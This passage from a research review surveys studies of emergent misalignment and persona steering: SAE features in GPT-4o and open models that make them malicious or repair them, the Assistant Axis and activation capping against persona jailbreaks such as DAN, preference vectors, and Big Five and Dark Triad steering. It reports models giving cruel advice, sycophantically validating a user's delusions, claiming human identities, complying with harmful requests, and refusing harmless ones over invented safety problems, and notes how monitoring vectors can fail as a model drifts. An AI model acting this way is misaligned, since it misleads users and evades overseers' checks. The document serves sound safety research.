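In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. This sometimes made the model misaligned too, but only when it had also become rather incoherent, and harmless datasets had almost as much effect as flawed ones. Activity in feature #10 barely rose in these models. One of them advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning, which is bad advice but doesn't sound much like a villain. Feature #10 seems to track one route to misalignment, so low activity in it doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

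### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Wang and colleagues' reuse of the 44 prompts favours features that scored well by chance. If all 1,000 candidates had a true misalignment rate of 5% and the researchers graded one answer per prompt, the luckiest candidate would typically get about 8 misaligned answers out of 44, or 18%. More answers per prompt would lower that figure. A score of 57% is far above what this kind of luck can produce, but differences of a few points between the ten features may mean little.

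If the features work unusually well on these 44 prompts, grading more answers to them would not correct for that. About a quarter of the prompts concern health, and others, such as the one about quick money, ask for unethical advice. A feature that makes a model give reckless advice will score well on these prompts but might have little effect in a conversation about history. The wider test covers more behaviours, but its 179 prompts overlap with the original 44, so it isn't a fully independent check.

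The ranking step does not depend on the 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated it using only 100 examples from each training dataset. Of the 2.1 million features, #31 ranked 45th, #55 ranked 47th, #10 ranked 58th and #89 ranked 73rd. A researcher with no test for misalignment could have found all four by reading through the top 100 features. Two of the other six, for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, did not reach the top 1,000, so the four main features look more reliable than those at the bottom of the original ten. The check did not measure how strongly any of them steers on new prompts.

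### Helpful features that fall during bad training

The search above considered only features that rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same SAE to find the 1,000 features that fell most after training on bad advice, and tested whether steering them back up would repair the misaligned models.

Steering with several of these features reduced misalignment. The most effective was #-1, the feature whose activation had fallen furthest after fine-tuning. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. No other feature in the group reduced misalignment this much without making the answers less coherent.

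Feature #-1 is most active on instructional and consumer-advice writing, which reminded the researcher of ChatGPT's default tone. In conversations, it peaks on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature. It was also among the features that differed most when GPT-4o answered the same questions as the assistant and as the user. Steering it up made answers clear, neutral and practical, and steering it down made them creative and whimsical. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Lu and colleagues found something similar, the Assistant Axis, by comparing hundreds of roles in other models.

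Most of the other repairing features also relate to answering questions or giving advice. One exception is a feature for sad news, which is active on obituaries and expressions of remorse.

Many features that repaired the misaligned models produced only limited misalignment when subtracted from GPT-4o, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features could both repair the misaligned models and misalign the original. OpenAI interprets the toxic and sarcastic features as driving misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it. On this reading, subtracting the helpful features does little when nothing is pushing the model towards bad behaviour.

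That is plausible, but how the features were selected may explain some of the difference. OpenAI chose the falling features for their power to repair and the rising ones for their power to misalign, so each group had an advantage on the test used to select it. This also makes it unfair to conclude that restoring helpful features repairs models better than subtracting toxic ones, as acknowledged in an appendix to the original study. Selection can't explain the whole difference, though, since the toxic and sarcastic features also did well on a test that wasn't used to select them.

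The success of #-1 is open to the same objection as large subtractions. Steering at every token by 0.4 times an activation's length probably does much more than return the feature to its old level. It may impose an instructional tone so strongly that a villain cannot appear.

### A replication on four open models

All of this concerns GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released. In the 2025 forum post *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each layer, they took the 200 features closest to the mean difference between the misaligned and the original model, then measured how much steering with each one raised the probability of a misaligned answer.

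Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues published a larger replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, in August 2026. It covers the same two models and two from Google, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The team fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice from the same field. This improves on a comparison with the original model because features that rise simply from training on medical text, for example, rise in both copies and cancel out.

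The researchers picked about 30 features per model from those that rose most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or something similar. They tested each feature at several strengths on eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers per question. Of the 126 candidates, 25 produced misalignment with incoherence at or below 10%.

| Model | Candidates that worked | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned after bad fine-tuning |
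|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 21.3% |

The last column gives the highest rate among the fine-tuned versions that also kept incoherence within 10%. Without that limit, the figures for Llama and Qwen would be about 27%, higher than steering achieved in either model. Even with the limit, steering beat fine-tuning in Llama by only 4 answers out of 240. So steering with one feature clearly produced a higher rate than harmful fine-tuning in Gemma 3, and perhaps in Gemma 2, but not clearly in Llama or Qwen.

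Gemma 3's strongest feature resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. It is active on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. When the feature was amplified, the model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that these were hypothetical. Without steering, copies of Gemma 3 trained on good advice gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The 62% therefore shows what amplifying this feature can make the model do, and is not evidence that the model tends to do it without steering.

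The figure also depends heavily on the choice of questions, since there are only eight. A feature that always misaligned the model on five of them and never on the other three would score 62.5%.

The rest of Gemma 3's features were much weaker. The second-best, for text that advocates lethal force, reached 12.5%, and a feature for sarcastic asides reached 11.3%. Sarcasm therefore plays a smaller part in this model than in GPT-4o. The sarcasm feature had risen more during training than the jailbreak persona, ranking between 24th and 32nd in the three fields, while the jailbreak persona ranked between 87th and 120th. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a feature's rise does not predict how well it steers.

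Three features in Gemma 2 each exceeded 30%, and none was dominant. Each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt. One made the model demand worship from the whole world, another made it lay down rules for how men and women should behave, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses. Most of the successful features in the study involve the pursuit of power or control.

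Arditi and Chen had also found three of Llama's four successful features, and one of Qwen's, using a different selection method. This agreement is encouraging, but both studies used the same SAEs for these models, so it shows only that the features don't depend on one way of choosing candidates.

### Random features

Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering strongly with any feature that rose during harmful fine-tuning would make a model misbehave. They picked 50 features at random from the same lists of features that had risen most and steered with each at several strengths. They recorded each feature's highest misalignment rate within the incoherence limit, then averaged these rates.

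| Model | Random features, average | Selected features, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

An average of 0.06% means about seven misaligned answers out of the 12,000 in the best runs of all 50 features. The selected and random groups differed by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.7). The averages for the selected features are low because four out of five candidates had little effect. Selected features were also 12.5 percentage points more likely than random ones to reach a misalignment rate of 10%.

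This is a strict test of specificity because the comparison features were real ones that had also risen in the misaligned models. It shows that reading what a feature responds to helps predict its effect, whereas knowing that it rose does not. However, the researchers tried additional steering strengths for features that looked promising, so the selected group may have been searched more thoroughly. They also report the test for three models but not for Gemma 3, which had by far the strongest result.

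The GPT-4o study had no random control group. Its search partly makes up for this, because the researchers steered the model with all 1,000 candidate features at the same strength and kept those with the largest effects. But all 1,000 had become more active during harmful fine-tuning, so they were not a random sample, and steering vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

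### Features that cause misalignment and features that repair it

Vetter and colleagues also subtracted the successful features from the misaligned models. The table gives four examples from Gemma 3. Each field's heading shows the misalignment rate before steering, and an asterisk marks results where incoherence exceeded 10%.

| Feature | Misalignment when amplified | Medical (35.0%) | Legal (25.4%) | Security (27.1%) |
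|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Lethal force advocacy | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1%* | 21.3%* |
| Sarcastic asides | 11.3% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Taboo content | 8.8% | 7.5% | 11.7%* | 10.8%* |

The jailbreak persona was effective at both producing misalignment and repairing it, though it repaired the model trained on legal advice less, as #10 had in GPT-4o. For the other features, the ability to produce misalignment was a poor guide to the ability to repair it. The feature for taboo content produced the least misalignment of the four, yet it repaired the medical model almost as much as the jailbreak persona did. The feature for lethal force produced more misalignment than the taboo feature but was much worse at repairing it.

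Steering up features whose activation had fallen after fine-tuning also reduced misalignment in the open models. In Llama, steering up a feature for statements about being an assistant cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. A feature for polite uncertainty cut Gemma 2's rate from 27.5% to 1.3%, and one for safety warnings cut Qwen's from 20.7% to 2.5%. Most of these effects also appeared in the legal and security models. This replicates OpenAI's finding with other SAEs and makes it less likely that #-1 was specific to GPT-4o.

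Vetter and colleagues suggest that repair works best when a feature matches the cause of the misalignment in that particular model. That would explain why a strong feature can fail, but not why features as different as polite uncertainty and megalomania can both repair Gemma 2 almost completely. The simplest explanation is that undoing the original change is only one of many ways to stop a model from sounding evil.

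### Whether training amplifies characters the model already had

Like the persona selection model, Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment starts from the idea that a model learns many characters in pre-training. In their account, training on bad advice makes villains and sarcastic commentators more active, because those characters would give such advice. These characters have other habits too, so the model also starts to do things like recommend bank robbery.

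Steering the original GPT-4o up along #10 provides the most direct support. The model had never trained on the bad advice, but this steering was enough to make it give malicious answers to the test questions, so a direction with this effect existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Steering the fine-tuned models down shows that their misalignment is sensitive to the same direction. These two results and the rise in #10's activity are better evidence together than any one of them is alone.

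Wang and colleagues also tested why training would favour this feature at all. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the training answers. They steered the original model with #10 and measured the change in loss over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$\Delta L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{steered}}(y_t)}{p(y_t)}$$

A negative change in loss means that steering made the answer more probable. Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss just by activating #10 more. The change in loss also worked as a crude detector of bad data. For single prompts, it distinguished incorrect from correct advice with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

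If feature #10 makes wrong advice more probable, it is a little odd that the model steered with it scores 0% for factual errors. Perhaps steering makes wrong answers more probable, but still not likely enough for the model to write them. In that case, other changes must produce the wrong advice itself, and #10 would mainly account for the malice that comes with it.

Reinforcement learning provides more support. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The model had no bad examples to imitate, only a score for each answer, yet it became broadly misaligned. Each score carries very little information, so the scores seem unlikely to have taught the model a detailed new personality. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the misaligned versions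 sometimes named other characters, including a "bad boy" persona and the well-known jailbreak character DAN.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although #10 did not fully return to its original level. Broad character changes that are this easy to cause and reverse look more like a shift between things the model can already do than like new learning.

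However, the method limits how much support the SAE results can give. The SAE was trained on a base model's activations on pre-training text, so it could only describe the fine-tuned models using features that existed before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had created an entirely new direction, the SAE would have missed it or spread it over several old features. The finding that old features rose is therefore partly a product of the method. Vetter and colleagues, who used SAEs in the same way, suggest addressing this with crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but can be applied across two models and might reveal features that only one of them has.

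The researchers also tried to find the text that might have formed these features. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each successful feature. Many of these documents described fictional villains, domination or manipulation, and they often came from fan sites and opinion blogs. The documents for sarcasm features had little in common except their ironic tone. Because the models' training data is secret, the search shows what kind of text the features respond to, but not where the models learned them.

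Fine-tuning on 1,000 lightly cleaned documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, although more such documents might be expected to bring out these characters if the documents had taught them to the model. The model that reached 4.6% was also incoherent 32% of the time. Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, within the incoherence limit, when the training data was questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration. Questions and answers inspired by random documents led to 4.0%. So both the villainous content and its form matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one, and that answers in an assistant's format may do this far more efficiently than stories. They could not separate the effect of the format from that of machine-written phrasing.

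*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (ICML 2026) proposes a rival explanation, that harmful training disrupts the model's ability to keep characters distinct. When given no character to play, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave questionnaire ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The original models did not, even when playing toxic characters. If emergent misalignment were simply a toxic character taking over, the two sets of answers should have looked alike. This evidence covers only behaviour on one kind of questionnaire, and steering with #10 might cause the same bunching, which would make the two explanations easier to reconcile.

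A stronger test of the original account would be to hold #10 at its old level throughout training on bad advice. If the model learned the bad advice but stayed harmless otherwise, that would show that the misalignment spreads through the rise in #10. Chen and colleagues' vaccine experiment comes close to this, since adding a persona vector during training prevented much of the trait from developing, but they used mean-difference vectors in smaller models. There is good evidence that activating #10 is one way to make GPT-4o malicious, and that #10 becomes more active when training on bad advice makes the model malicious. It is still unknown how much of that malice depends on #10.

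## Steering a model that is playing different characters

Researchers usually extract a persona vector from a model's answers as a chat assistant, then assume that the vector means the same thing wherever they use it. But the same model can also play a pirate, a therapist or a villain. Let $c$ be the character and $B$ a score for some behaviour. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ then has the effect

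$$E_c(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[B \mid do(h \to h + \alpha v),\, c\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[B \mid c\right]$$

Steering along the direction should have a similar effect on every character if the direction has a fixed meaning, except on those who already score near the top or bottom of the scale. If the meaning depends on the character, steering that makes the assistant more assertive could affect the villain quite differently.

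### From 275 roles to one axis

In the Assistant Axis study of January 2026, Lu and colleagues mapped how a model's characters relate to each other before steering between them. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they wrote 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 per role. One question was how they view people who take credit for others' work.

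A grader model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers for each role, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters near the other. When the model answered without a role, its average activation was 3% of the way from the consultants' end to the other. On the other main directions, it was closer to the middle.

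The first direction therefore seems to measure how much the model is behaving as its usual self. To get a version that other researchers could reproduce, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of the $n$ fully played roles from the average for the default assistant:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{a}_r$$

This is the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity to the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The researchers recommend the subtraction over the first principal component, which might capture something else in another model. OpenAI used an SAE to find a similar direction, feature #-1, in GPT-4o.

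### Steering away from the Assistant

For the main steering test, the researchers chose 50 roles that a model can play while remaining an AI, such as lawyer or debugger. Under each role they asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen playing a debugger gave its own name and named Tongyi Lab as its developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and as an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

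All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both about equally often. At higher steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

At moderate strengths, steering mainly removes the model's usual description of itself, and the prompt determines what replaces it. For example, when the prompt assigns the role of an economist, the model's answers describe an economist with a birthplace. The mystical style at high strengths depends less on the prompt, perhaps because the vector was computed partly from characters such as prophets, ghosts and bards.

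The axis also means something slightly different in a model that has never been trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axes from two post-trained models, added them to the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the axis seems to represent helpful human professionals before post-training, and post-training seems to add the association with being an AI.

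### Jailbreaks and activation capping

Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a character who would comply with harmful requests. On 1,100 pairs of such a character and a harmful question, the three models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Without the character, the rates were between 0.5% and 4.5%. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

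Constant steering pushes every activation, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a conditional version, activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it changes an activation $h$ as follows:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min\left(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

Capping leaves an activation unchanged if its projection onto the axis is above the threshold $\tau$, and raises the projection to exactly $\tau$ if it is below. Despite the name, this sets a minimum. The researchers applied capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to later part of the network.

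This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut from the original rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the lack of any overall loss may be partly luck. None of the four benchmarks measures acting or fiction writing, the abilities that confining a model to its default character seems most likely to harm.

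Capping gives better evidence about causes than a large push does. It never moves the projection past a value that occurs naturally, so it avoids the objection that subtracting a huge vector could suppress almost anything. The result suggests that moving away from the Assistant end of the axis contributes to many of the harmful answers. However, the threshold is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping must also change many activations that would not have led to harmful answers.

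A model can also move away from the Assistant end without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with one of three other AI models playing the user. The models under study stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in discussions of AI consciousness.

In one test conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Given the same user messages with capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The researchers describe the original answers as sycophantic, so this is a case of sycophancy appearing as the model moved away from its usual character.

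### A direction for what the model prefers

The Assistant Axis measures distance from one character, so it is unsurprising that its effects depend on which other character is available. A direction for preferences is a better test of whether meanings are fixed. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, extracted one from a model's choices, without mean differences or an SAE:

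1. They showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and had it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition maths and harmful requests.
2. They gave each task $i$ a utility $\mu_i$, fitted so that the differences between utilities best explained the choices.
3. They recorded the activation $x$ at the token that ends the user's message, and fitted a linear formula to predict the utility from it:

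$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

The weights $w$ are the preference vector. The model had no character prompt at this stage, so the vector comes entirely from the default Assistant. The vector's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 on tasks not used for fitting.

To steer a choice between two tasks, the researchers added the vector to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from the tokens of the second. Increasing the strength from −6% to +6% of an activation's typical length raised the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. These strengths are small compared with the 40% that OpenAI used in its first search of GPT-4o's features.

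They then repeated the test with six characters: an AI that believes it is conscious, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross. The Assistant's vector controlled the choices of all six. On average, it raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%. In this sense the vector does have a stable meaning, roughly "choose this".

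### The same push on an evil character and on the Assistant

What counts as good on the vector depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues inserted answers to matched harmful and harmless requests into the conversation, as if the model had given them, and recorded the vector's scores. They also steered both characters on open-ended questions by adding the vector at every token, and a grader rated how evil the answers were on a scale that starts at 1.

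| Measure in Gemma 3 27B | Default Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Score for harmful answers minus score for harmless ones | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Evilness without steering | about 1 | 3.14 |
| Evilness, steered at +3% | about 1 | 4.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests without steering | 0% | 0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, steered at +3% | 45% | 95% |

The Assistant's evilness score stayed at the bottom of the scale (1.02) at every steering strength tested. The same steering made the evil character almost as evil as the scale allows, and it appeared to make the contrarian more contrarian. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever character is active, rather than containing fixed content such as "evil". On their reading, a villain becomes more villainous because it approves more strongly of what villains like, while the Assistant has no cruelty to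 amplify.

The vector seems to make the model more favourable towards whatever it is given, including, for the evil character, the cruel role in its own prompt. This fits the last row of the table better than the idea that steering makes each character more like itself, which would have made the Assistant more reluctant to help with harmful requests. Instead, its compliance rose from 0% to 45%, and to 65% at +5%. Steering in the other direction made it refuse harmless requests because of safety problems it had invented.

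Part of the rise from 3.14 to 4.9 may also come from fewer refusals. When the unsteered model was assigned the evil character and asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to play the part and recommended empathy, even though the test used questions about the model itself, which supposedly gave it nothing to refuse. The 3.14 average could therefore mix refusals that score near 1 with evil answers that score near 5. If so, steering mostly made the model play the character more often, and it is less clear whether the character itself became more evil.

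Gilg and colleagues have good evidence against the simplest version of another explanation, that the vector increases obedience to the character prompt. When they added the vector to a harmless task and subtracted it from a harmful one, Damien Kross chose the harmless task, against his instructions. The vector also changes the behaviour of the Assistant, which has no character prompt to obey.

In Qwen 3.5 122B, an equivalent vector predicted preferences even better than in Gemma but barely steered them. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, pushes similar in size to those used on Gemma changed the chance of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, and pushes up to 40 times as large changed it by at most 17. Removing the vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the vector can control choices without being necessary for them.

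The results for characters created by training are mixed. A vector from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the assumption that they shared the Assistant's preferences. But in the larger Qwen model, the Assistant's vector did not predict the preferences of a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist (r = −0.10). Tests with prompted characters may therefore be a poor guide to a model that has become malicious through training.

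### Extracting the same trait from different characters

Another way to test for a fixed meaning is to repeat the extraction while the model plays different characters. For each character, a researcher computes a mean-difference vector for a trait, such as assertiveness, from that character's answers. The character's general style largely cancels out because it is present in both of the groups of answers being compared. If the model represents assertiveness the same way for every character, these vectors should match the one from the default Assistant.

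*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that vectors for the same trait differ materially between characters. The differences were consistent across the traits and characters tested. Where the vectors were less alike, steering with them produced different behaviour, and they differed in how well they worked as probes for detecting the trait. According to the study, vectors from the default Assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that character, which is when developers most need to monitor it.

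The steering and probe results are important here because a low similarity between two vectors proves little by itself. When Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate preference vector for each character, the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.09, yet a vector from one character still predicted another's preferences fairly well. Suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two such vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The correlation between the scores that the two vectors give is

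$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

This equals the cosine similarity if the activations vary equally and independently in every dimension, which they don't. If most of the variation lies along a few directions that both vectors partly align with, their scores will be similar even when the vectors are almost perpendicular. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found a related problem in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where cosine similarity between activations can miss differences between personas in dialogue that a fitted linear projection reveals.

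The findings on preferences and traits are compatible if each character's vector has a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. The shared part would explain why the Assistant's vector steers Damien Kross. The individual part would explain why the Assistant's vector predicts his preferences less well than those of more ordinary characters. The size of each part probably depends on the trait. Any character needs a general idea of "choose this", but a drill sergeant and a diplomat may be assertive in very different ways.

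### When the character changes during a conversation

A model can change characters within a single conversation, and the meaning of a direction can change as it does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B with a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They fitted it on general questions, including some asked after the user had declared an "opposite day" on which every answer should be wrong. They included these so that the direction would not simply track which answer the model was expected to give.

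They then gave the model a scripted conversation about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy, in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, false answers about chakras were closer to the "true" end of the direction than true answers, and the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to 0%. On basic science questions, its accuracy was still 95%, and the direction still separated true answers from false ones.

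A script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious repeatedly reversed the pattern, depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to the role the model is playing and doubt that its underlying knowledge has changed.

For steering, they fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the model will say yes. At the start of a conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer no. With a conversation about consciousness, the effect was the same before and after. They tested so few conversations that it is hard to say how common reversals are, but a vector that works in a short test can evidently have the opposite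 effect later in a conversation.

### Using a vector away from the default Assistant

These results make it risky to rely on a vector taken from the default Assistant in the conversations where developers might want one. Suppose a company uses such a vector to monitor sycophancy, and the model drifts away from the Assistant during a long conversation with a distressed user. If the model now represents flattery differently, the monitor could show a low reading while the flattery gets worse, and subtracting the vector might not reduce it.

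A researcher can check for this by measuring $E_c(\alpha)$ under several characters and at several points in long conversations, especially to see whether its sign changes. Extracting the vector from more than one character should also help. When Gilg and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 2,000 but drew them from four characters instead of one, the average correlation between predicted and actual preferences for other characters rose from 0.49 to 0.71.

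The Assistant Axis could show when a model has moved outside the range where a vector was tested, but it would not show which character the model had moved to. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers.

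## Whether a steered trait carries over to other tests

A trait is a disposition only if it shows across the situations that call for it. A conscientious person, for example, meets deadlines and keeps a tidy desk. So if steering changes a trait, and not just one way of answering, steering a model once should change several kinds of behaviour. Some researchers have tested this by steering a model once and comparing its questionnaire answers, advice and choices in games.

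### Personality features pushed both ways

The Big Five are the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for an SAE feature for each one in an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters:

1. A language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, such as a boss waiting for a project, but one ends with a reaction typical of people high in the trait and the other with the opposite.
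2. The researchers kept features that were active on at least 80 more sentences on one side than on the other, and on at least 100 of the 500 on one side.
3. They steered the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answered open questions. A language model judged whether the answers stayed coherent and changed in line with the trait, and psychologists audited its judgements.
4. They chose one feature per trait for the main tests.

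The third step was necessary because a candidate could match a trait in text without affecting the model's behavior. One was active on 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the careless ones, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. The audit mattered too, because a panel of three psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the language model judge's choices in a trial with 723 candidates. The judge approved 286 and the panel approved 138, with 103 in common. The final rule was still lenient, since a feature needed to work on only one of its questions, according to the follow-up by Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), *From Representations to Behaviors*.

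The main test described everyday situations and had the model choose between pieces of advice. The table shows how often it chose advice typical of people high in the trait.

| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
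| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

Steering raised and lowered four traits but barely changed openness. At least 94% of answers remained usable throughout, compared with at most 28% when neuroticism was steered with a mean-difference vector. The steering strength is unclear because the January paper gives it as 5 times each feature's maximum, while the July follow-up reports identical scores at 1 times the maximum.

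Zhang and colleagues then applied the same features to a test of social abilities. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill from 44.7% to 52.1% but reduced attention to detail from 50.0% to 41.2%. They argue that such trade-offs match what psychologists find in people, but some of the matches are loose. They describe a pronounced gain in creative skill from raising openness, but the score was 63.3% with and without it. The neuroticism feature increased social warmth, which they attribute to more emotional writing, but a decrease would have been at least as easy to explain. Some abilities are also tested with very few questions. The percentages for artistic skill are consistent with a total of 13, so extraversion's gain from 62% to 77% would be a difference of two questions.

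General damage from steering can't explain all of these changes, because attention to detail got worse when the researchers raised agreeableness, extraversion or neuroticism, and better when they lowered any of them. But since all three traits had the same effect, the cause may be something they share, such as a more emotional style. Testing unrelated features on the same abilities would help settle this.

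A steered trait can also disappear when the prompt changes. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Big Five vectors smoothly shifted a model's choices between two self-descriptions. When the prompt described a character, the model followed that description and the vectors had no effect at any steering strength.

### How large the Dark Triad effect is

The Dark Triad consists of three antisocial traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B respond to 140 statements from personality questionnaires, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind person. They then amplified the three SAE features that differed most between the two sets of responses. The features' labels are "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and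 "acting without consequences".

They used five tests. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 5 unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Triad questionnaire (27 statements) | 2.56 | 3.31 |
| Empathy questionnaire (36 statements): callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Empathy questionnaire: cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| New scenarios (12) | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Moral dilemmas (20): harmful action endorsed | 20% | 49% |
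| Deception game (6 rounds) | – | no change |

For the new scenarios, the paper reports an effect size of $d = 10.62$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{steered}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unsteered}}}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}} \approx \frac{2.15 - 1.38}{0.073} \approx 10.6$$

Psychologists usually call a $d$ of 0.8 large, but the 10.62 here isn't directly comparable with results from studies of people. In those studies, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, whereas here it reflects how much five runs of the same model differed on the same 12 questions. The model answered each question with a single digit, so the runs were nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. If a group of people had shown the same 0.77-point rise with a standard deviation of 0.8 (an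 invented figure), $d$ would have been about 1.

A Machiavellian system prompt without steering raised the scenario score to 4.83, close to the maximum ($d$ = 106.89). Steering had a moderate effect by comparison.

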